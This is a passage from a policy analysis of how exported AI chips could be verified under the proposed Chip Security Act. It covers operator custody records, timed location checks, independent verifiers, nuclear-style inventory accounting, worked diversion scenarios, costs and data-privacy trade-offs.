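The May 2025 bill would have required a license holder to report promptly if it obtained "credible information" that someone had moved a chip, diverted it to another user or tampered with it. The June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to include a reporting requirement in its final rule. That weakens the duty, but the event that could trigger a report under the amendment is better suited to chip evidence than the May bill's trigger.

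Commerce could require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after allowing a reasonable time for repairs or another check. Suppose 700 of the 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi didn't reply, and 690 came back online within a week. The operator would have to report the other ten even if it did not know where they were. Under the older wording, it might have argued that a missing reply was not credible information.

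This only helps if an expected confirmation can fail to arrive. A company that relied on its own statements would have no missing replies to report. The equivalent would be a discrepancy in its inventory, which the company would be the first, and possibly the only, party to know about.

Every version lets Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current end user but doesn't require it to. The 2025 versions let Commerce request the information from license holders, and the June amendment extends this to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution or export. Commerce could therefore get a shipping list from Nvidia and compare it with the cloud company's inventory, or question the contractor that guards the building. Using these powers would be the cheapest way under the amendment to introduce some independent evidence, and Commerce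 could do so even if it accepted operator statements as the main mechanism.

### Kill switches and hardware changes

Nvidia responded to early calls for remote shutdown features by stating that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) noted that the act would not mandate them. The July 2025 draft had already made this explicit, and the June 2026 amendment has a similar clause.

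The clause is a rule of construction that bars officials and courts from reading the act as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The clause leaves companies free to build such features, and a separate law could still require them.

It is less clear whether Commerce could require one under its existing powers. Another rule of construction preserves those powers, but a chip company would surely cite the kill-switch clause as evidence that Congress didn't want the department to require one.

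Similarly, the act may not be read as directing Commerce to mandate a location-verification mechanism that requires physical changes to the chip. The July 2025 draft had excluded any "hardware-based" mechanism, which was confusing because even a firmware check relies on a key inside the hardware. The June wording makes it clearer that Commerce could require firmware that uses circuits already in the chip.

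These limits leave most of the evidence available at a site run by a trusted operator, because signed replies, landmark servers, counts and inspections don't require a redesigned chip. An expiring usage license is different because its purpose is to slow or stop the chip. A government that wanted protection against a takeover by the host state would have to look outside the Chip Security Act.

### Is location verification feasible?

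The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, trade associations also argued in a letter that the technology needs years of further review and that it should be validated "at a global deployment scale" before the bill takes effect.

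Nvidia's engineers may have been more confident. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a November 2026 interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could build the safeguards. He remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but acknowledged that they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. A sponsor's memory of a friendly technical meeting is not strong evidence on its own.

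The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia now has a working service, Fleet Intelligence. The association's claim that the method might be infeasible is therefore hard to defend for a basic check of which country a chip is in. "Untested" is a fairer criticism if it refers to operators who try to cheat, because nobody has published a large test against such an operator.

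The dispute also matters legally, because the amendment lets Commerce require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. Commerce could include timed checks in its first rule if they met that standard. Otherwise, they would probably have to wait for the later upgrades, and trusted operators would have another reason to offer statements alone. A working commercial service before enactment weakens any argument for waiting.

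Some of the supporters' replies are too optimistic. The Action Fund argues that chips already transmit data on temperature and power use, so adding software to verify location would take little technical change. That is true for an honest customer locating its own equipment, but proving a location to BIS takes more when the operator might be lying.

The trade associations oppose deploying the technology until it has worked at global scale, but it can't work at that scale until somebody deploys it. The Commerce Department could avoid this problem by starting in a few countries, since the amendment lets requirements vary by region. Large cloud companies would be useful early participants because they have skilled staff and can help investigate false alarms.

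Both sides have commercial or political interests. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, quoting NBC News, describes a letter in which six companies that track sensitive shipments backed the act and argued that it would make US chip companies more competitive. A tracking requirement might bring those six companies business, and chip companies might lose sales because of it. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, supports location verification as standard practice on national-security grounds. That position is closer to the original bill than to a list of options that would let a trusted operator choose something other than location verification.

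The industry's objection was also strongest against the original bill. By March 2026, the drafts had for eight months listed audits and company statements as alternatives to timed checks. A chip company could still fear that Commerce would require the checks, but Congress was no longer proposing to require them of everyone.

### Plans that ask for both layers

Researchers generally propose combining more kinds of evidence than the act would require. Avellar and Grunewald would combine records, inspections and replies from the chips, while CSET would pair timed checks with inspections. An operator's declaration alone would not be enough under either plan.

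The government rules and company policies closest to a US cloud firm are much lighter:

| Rule or proposal | Evidence from the operator's side | Evidence from chips | Both required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 BIS rule, for US firms in the five added countries | Supplier's reports | None | No |
| Nvidia's policy for neoclouds outside the United States | Visits by Nvidia | Fleet Intelligence | Yes, but US firms are exempt |
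| May 2025 bill | Reports of known problems | Location verification | Largely the chip layer |
| June 2026 amendment | Audits or statements | Timed checks | Only if Commerce decides so |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Records and inspections | Signed and timed replies | Yes |
| CSET | Inspections after a lead | Third-party timed checks | Yes |

The exemptions overlap. A US cloud company in Malaysia needs no export license for its chips, and Nvidia doesn't require it to use Fleet Intelligence. If the act passed and Commerce accepted the company's statements, the company would not have to supply chip evidence under the export rules, Nvidia's policy or the act. The act would still require the company to give the government regular statements about chips already in its racks, whereas the current reports come from the supplier.

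Each exemption is reasonable on its own, because these companies are less likely to smuggle chips than an unknown reseller. But all three rest on the same judgment about the same companies. If that judgment were wrong about one regional unit, no other check would correct it. CNAS's 2023 suggestion to inspect trusted cloud companies less often was more cautious, because it would have kept some inspections.

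BIS might not need the act in order to require both layers. It can attach conditions to an export license, so it could require a US cloud company in the UAE to let a third party time its chips' responses. The same company would need no license in Malaysia, so BIS would first have to limit the exclusion to companies that supplied chip evidence.

### Security in exchange for easier exports

Another approach is to reward companies for making their chips easier to verify. The original bill anticipated that better security might allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. The July 2025 draft suggested faster license processing for chips with enhanced mechanisms. The June 2026 amendment would only require Commerce to include in its reports any recommendations for relaxing controls on chips that have the mechanisms, not to adopt them. Burga's proposal for conditional export controls,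 described earlier with usage licenses, is based on a similar exchange.

Speed alone could be a valuable reward. Grunewald's audit estimates imply a price of about $50,000 per chip, or $5 billion for 100,000. If a company had already paid for them and its money cost 8% a year, each month of waiting for a license would cost:

$5 billion × 0.08 ÷ 12 ≈ $33 million

That is more than twice the highest estimate for running a worldwide network of landmark servers for a year. A company in this position might volunteer for timed checks if doing so shortened the wait by even a few weeks.

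A reward for supplying chip evidence has to be something the company doesn't already have. Faster licensing could persuade a US cloud company to supply that evidence in the UAE, where it needs a license. It would give the company no reason to do so in Malaysia, where the November rule already gives it access without requiring evidence from its chips.

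## Which threats defeat each layer alone, and how would both be run together?

The table assumes the operator bought its chips from another company, which holds the chips' root of trust. The last column includes any inspection made because the operator's records and the chips' replies don't match.

| Threat | Custody alone | Chip evidence alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft in transit | A short delivery, if the warehouse counts honestly | Chips that never make a first reply | Which chips are missing and who last signed for them |
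| Dishonest employee | Often just a fault report | Silence that looks like a breakdown | A fault report with no returned part |
| Company collusion | A full inventory | Silent or slow chips, if the hardware has left | A contradiction that the operator must explain |
| Nearby partner site | A full inventory | Valid replies, unless a sealed landmark is in the hall | Chips missing from the hall |
| Barred remote customer | The customer's name, or a front company's | Nothing | No more than custody alone |
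| Forged chip replies | The loss, if the operator is honest | Valid replies | An empty rack where a chip seems to be replying |
| Compromised landmark | Accurate records, if the operator is honest | A false pass or a false alarm | A conflict with other landmarks or the records |
| Quiet coercion | Normal-looking reports | Valid replies | Nothing, unless somebody speaks out |
| Open seizure | An immediate call from the staff | Valid replies, then perhaps silence | Prompt warning and a list of the lost chips, which still work |

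A regulator worried mainly about barred customers or quiet coercion should fund customer audits and ways for employees to speak freely. For most of the other threats, the two layers can produce conflicting evidence about the same chips, which is useful only if someone compares the evidence and acts on the differences.

### Four parties at one site

In the Abu Dhabi example, a US cloud company runs 100,000 Nvidia chips under a BIS license. That license could divide the work so that no party checks itself.

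| Party | Job | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Supplies the shipping list and certificates, and confirms returned parts | BIS, using export filings |
| Operator | Keeps custody, screens customers and explains missing replies | The verifier |
| Independent verifier | Runs the landmark servers, chooses when to challenge the chips and inspects the site | BIS |
| BIS | Keeps the registry, sets the alarm thresholds and decides what happens to the license | The Commerce Department's inspector general |

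Saudi Arabia already has a site with an outside verifier. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) explains that the consultancy is the Commerce-approved "third-party security consultant" for the AI chips in Shaheen III, a supercomputer at the research university KAUST. The checks there follow directly from the conditions of the BIS export license. The consultancy wants more projects to have such a verifier and discloses that it has a stake in the idea. It concedes that its showcase projects had unusual advantages, including backing from heads of state and individually negotiated licenses, and it leaves open how to accredit verifiers and control their conflicts of interest. The Saudi case is good evidence that BIS can write an outside verifier into a license, but weaker evidence that the verifier would catch a dishonest operator.

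BIS could test its verifier in Abu Dhabi by secretly arranging for the operator's head office to switch off 50 chips for a week. If the verifier didn't report them, BIS would know that something was wrong with the servers or the people watching them.

BIS needs checking too. In a May 2026 audit of controls on exports to Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department's inspector general found weaknesses in how BIS selected high-risk shipments for checks, documented the results and completed enforcement actions (Commerce OIG, 2026). A June audit noted that export control officers verify less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce OIG, 2026). More alarms from Abu Dhabi would achieve little if BIS handled them with the same weaknesses.

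Timed checks can place a chip only to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The verifier would therefore need a sealed landmark in each hall as well as landmarks outside the site.

### Borrowing from nuclear bookkeeping

When nuclear inspectors compare an operator's records with their own counts, the basic calculation is the "material unaccounted for", which for chips would be:

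unaccounted for = opening count + arrivals − confirmed departures − closing count

Suppose the Abu Dhabi site starts its first quarter with 100,000 chips. Over the next three months 113 fail, and 113 replacements arrive. Nvidia has confirmed the return of 78 failed chips, and the other 35 are still on their way. The operator counts 100,000 chips in its racks at the end of the quarter:

100,000 + 113 − 78 − 100,000 = 35

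All 35 should match open repair entries and courier records. Chips are separate objects, like fuel assemblies, so every one should have an explanation. At a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, by contrast, the records rarely match the measured amount exactly because of measurement errors.

Balanced books can still be false. If an employee had sold 200 chips but included them in the closing count, the formula would still give 35. Nuclear inspectors therefore also measure a random sample themselves. For chips, the verifier would rely on their signed replies and open some of the servers during visits.

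Inspectors also need evidence about what happens between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and Avellar and Grunewald describe a system that adds laser scanners to create a virtual boundary around guarded items. People move around data-center racks all day, so a laser boundary would work better around a storeroom of spare chips. For chips in the racks, signed replies could provide the evidence between visits.

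Nuclear inspections are based on agreements with the inspected state. In Abu Dhabi, the license binds the operator, but the host state decides whether an inspector gets a visa. The license should treat a refused visa as a failed inspection, even if the operator did not cause the refusal.

### From a missed reply to an inspection

Avellar and Grunewald suggest running timed checks continuously to detect problems first, then using video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. At the Abu Dhabi site, the verifier could challenge all 100,000 chips once a day at a random time and make four unannounced visits a year. The deadlines below are illustrative.

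| Time after first missed reply | Next step |
|---|---|
| One hour | The verifier's servers challenge the silent chips again |
| Three days | The verifier sends head office a list of chips that are still silent |
| Five days | The operator gives a rack position and a reason for each |
| Seven days | Site staff show a random sample on live video, following the verifier's instructions |
| Ten days | An inspector arrives if 25 or more chips remain unexplained |
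| Fourteen days | BIS pauses new shipments if the inspector found chips missing or could not get in |

An inspector should be sent within 48 hours if a registered chip replies from another site, a failed part has not reached Nvidia after six weeks, or the operator reports 20 or more failures in a week. About nine failures a week would be normal, but BIS would have to raise the threshold of 20 if comparable sites turned out to have more than nine.

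Without the three-day wait, there would be too many false alarms to investigate. If 700 chips failed to reply at each daily count, the site would record about 255,000 missed replies a year. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, warned in Export Compliance Daily (2025) that chip-security features would cause many "false positives" and that BIS would have to investigate each report. He preferred paperwork, end-use checks and supply-chain tracing. His warning is a good reason for the verifier to filter replies before BIS sees them, but tracing a chip's paperwork is also easier when the investigator knows which day the chip disappeared.

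The operator should know the consequences of an unresolved alarm in advance. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not announced when foreign neoclouds must comply with its new location requirement or what happens if they refuse. A BIS license could specify a pause in new shipments for an overdue explanation, suspension for blocking an inspection, and revocation if the company itself took part in diversion. BIS has relevant experience because, as Grunewald points out, it already vets companies, coordinates site visits and revokes authorizations under its Validated End-User program.

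### A cooling leak

One Tuesday night, 1,100 chips are missing from the count, about 400 more than usual. The extra 400 are in 50 servers in the same row. Three days later they are still missing, so the verifier sends the list to head office. The operator replies with a fault report showing that a leaking coolant pipe forced the staff to shut down the row. Replacement parts will take several more days.

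The report is plausible, but a thief could have written the same one. On day seven, a technician shows the row on live video. Labels are easy to fake and the servers have no power, so the verifier picks five of them and asks the staff to move them to a working row. All 40 chips in those servers then give valid replies. If ten of the 50 servers had been replicas, there was a 69% chance that at least one would have been among the five picked.

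The row restarts on day nine. Of the 400 chips, 397 reply, and the other three enter the repair queue. No inspector has had to travel, and the verifier covers the incident in one line of its monthly report to BIS.

### Forty chips on a truck

Some months later, a regional manager and a technician remove five servers with 40 working chips and report every chip as broken. Nine other chips fail that week for ordinary reasons. All 49 have fault reports, so an alarm triggered only by unexplained silence would stay off, but 49 is well above the threshold of 20.

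The verifier informs BIS and the compliance team at head office, but not the site. Two inspectors arrive within 48 hours and ask to see the failed chips. The manager says a courier has already collected all 40, but the courier has no record of this and Nvidia has not received them.

The chips' replies help the inspectors search the operator's records. All 40 chips answered Sunday's count and missed Monday's, so the inspectors need only the door logs and camera footage from between the two counts. Without the replies, they might have had to search weeks of records. The logs show a truck leaving the loading dock on Sunday night, whereas the replies alone would have shown only when the chips stopped replying.

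BIS pauses a planned shipment of 10,000 chips until the verifier has inspected a larger sample of the site. At the chip price and financing cost used earlier, the delay costs the company about $3.3 million a month. Head office hands over the manager's messages, so BIS leaves the existing license in place. BIS would have had good reason to suspend the license if head office had protected him.

The 40 chips may already be in another country. BIS lists them as missing, and Nvidia revokes their certificates in case any of them responds again.

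A more patient thief could stay below the weekly threshold by taking five chips a month, but would still face the six-week deadline for returned parts.

### Costs and staff time

Grunewald estimates that auditing a million chips would cost $2.5 million a year, which scales to $250,000 for 100,000 chips. His figures imply 84 visits a year at about $3,000 each. Fewer, longer visits would suit one large site better. The estimate below allows for four routine visits and two after alarms.

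| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | Six, each with two inspectors for a week, at $40,000 | $240,000 |
| Monitoring | Two full-time verifier staff at $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Landmarks | Ten servers at $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Operator's staff | Two full-time people at $200,000 | $400,000 |
| BIS oversight | Half of one position at $500,000 | $250,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1.54 million** |

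The landmark price is the one used in the higher published network estimates. The BIS figure comes from the agency's 2026 budget request of $106 million for 226 enforcement positions, or about $470,000 each (BIS, 2025). The other staffing and travel figures are assumptions, and the total could easily be off by a factor of two.

The arrangement costs $1.54 million a year, or about $15 per chip. That is 0.03% of the chips' purchase price of about $5 billion, and even twice the total would be small by comparison.

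Staff may be harder to find than money. The arrangement would take just under five person-years annually, nearly all of it outside BIS. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need three people for two to five months to start an auditing program and six to 14 people to run it. BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its 2027 budget request would raise the number of these officers stationed abroad from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq.

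Visits account for only about 16% of the estimated cost. That fits CSET's finding, reported in Tavenner's interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that timed checks are the better first line of defense. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks did. The comparison leaves out other things an inspector might notice, such as an undeclared data hall.

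Grunewald lists the large accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, and chip manufacturers as possible auditors. A testing company seems the best fit in Abu Dhabi, because Nvidia's part in the scheme needs outside checking and a large accounting firm may already have the operator as a client. BIS would approve the audit plan and could penalize a verifier that didn't carry it out.

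### What the data could give away

A company that lets outsiders monitor the chips in its data center gives them information they could misuse. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the general problem the "transparency-security tradeoff", in which the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less secure.

Tech Policy Press warns that tracking could expose sensitive sites more than it protects them. BIS and the host state already know where the Abu Dhabi data center is, so its address is less sensitive than the daily counts. After the Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers in March, Iran could have learned what it had hit from a list of the halls that had stopped responding. The verifier should therefore keep the raw replies encrypted, delete them after a few months and send BIS only totals and unresolved cases.

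The operator's competitors would also like to know how often its chips fail and how fast it is expanding. Transformer notes that timed checks wouldn't expose the data the chips are processing, but some landmarks might run in a competitor's cloud. The chips' identities should be encrypted so that only the verifier can read them, and the verifier should accept penalties for leaks.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that American agencies and hospitals use the same kinds of chips, so a flaw in the location feature could reveal where those chips are, and older chips might keep the flaw for years. Nvidia could leave the feature out of the firmware for domestic customers, but it would then have to maintain two versions. It could also let outside researchers test the code before release. Neither step removes the risk, but the timed reply would add little new code because the signing function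 already exists for confidential computing.

The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, responds to fears of backdoors and spyware by citing the bill's clause against requiring kill switches. That clause doesn't address who may see location data or how long they may keep it, so BIS would need separate rules for both.

The verifier would attract hackers, especially if it monitored many sites. Hackers who broke in could steal records or fake a result, but they couldn't shut down the chips if the verifier held no keys that control them. Using several verifiers would limit the damage from any one break-in.

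Inspectors may also see things in the building that the host state wants to keep secret. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If the Abu Dhabi operator also served the military, it could do that work in a separate building that was outside the license and had no controlled chips. Inspecting licensed chips would be much harder if they were in the same secure hall as a ministry's servers.

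### Where one layer is enough

Suppose the same US company has 400 chips in Ireland. One internal landmark and a short annual visit might cost $40,000, or $100 per chip, more than six times the per-chip cost in Abu Dhabi. If the chips were H100s and all of them were smuggled into China, they would add less than 0.1% to the computing power that Epoch AI estimates has already been smuggled there. Irish police and courts would probably help with an investigation, and a takeover by the Irish state is very unlikely.

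An operator statement and chip registry entries would be enough for that site. If nearby landmarks were already serving other customers, an occasional remote check would cost almost nothing and might be worth adding, but inspectors would be more useful in the Gulf or Southeast Asia.

BIS should apply such an exemption to a company's total holdings in a country rather than to each building. Otherwise, an operator could spread 100,000 chips across 250 sites with 400 each and escape the second layer. The exemption should also end if a site grows quickly or reports an unusual number of failures.

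Chip evidence is also poor value at a large site if the operator designed the chips and issued their keys, and no outsider recorded those keys at the factory. BIS would learn more there by spending the example's $650,000 landmark and monitoring budget on 16 more inspections.
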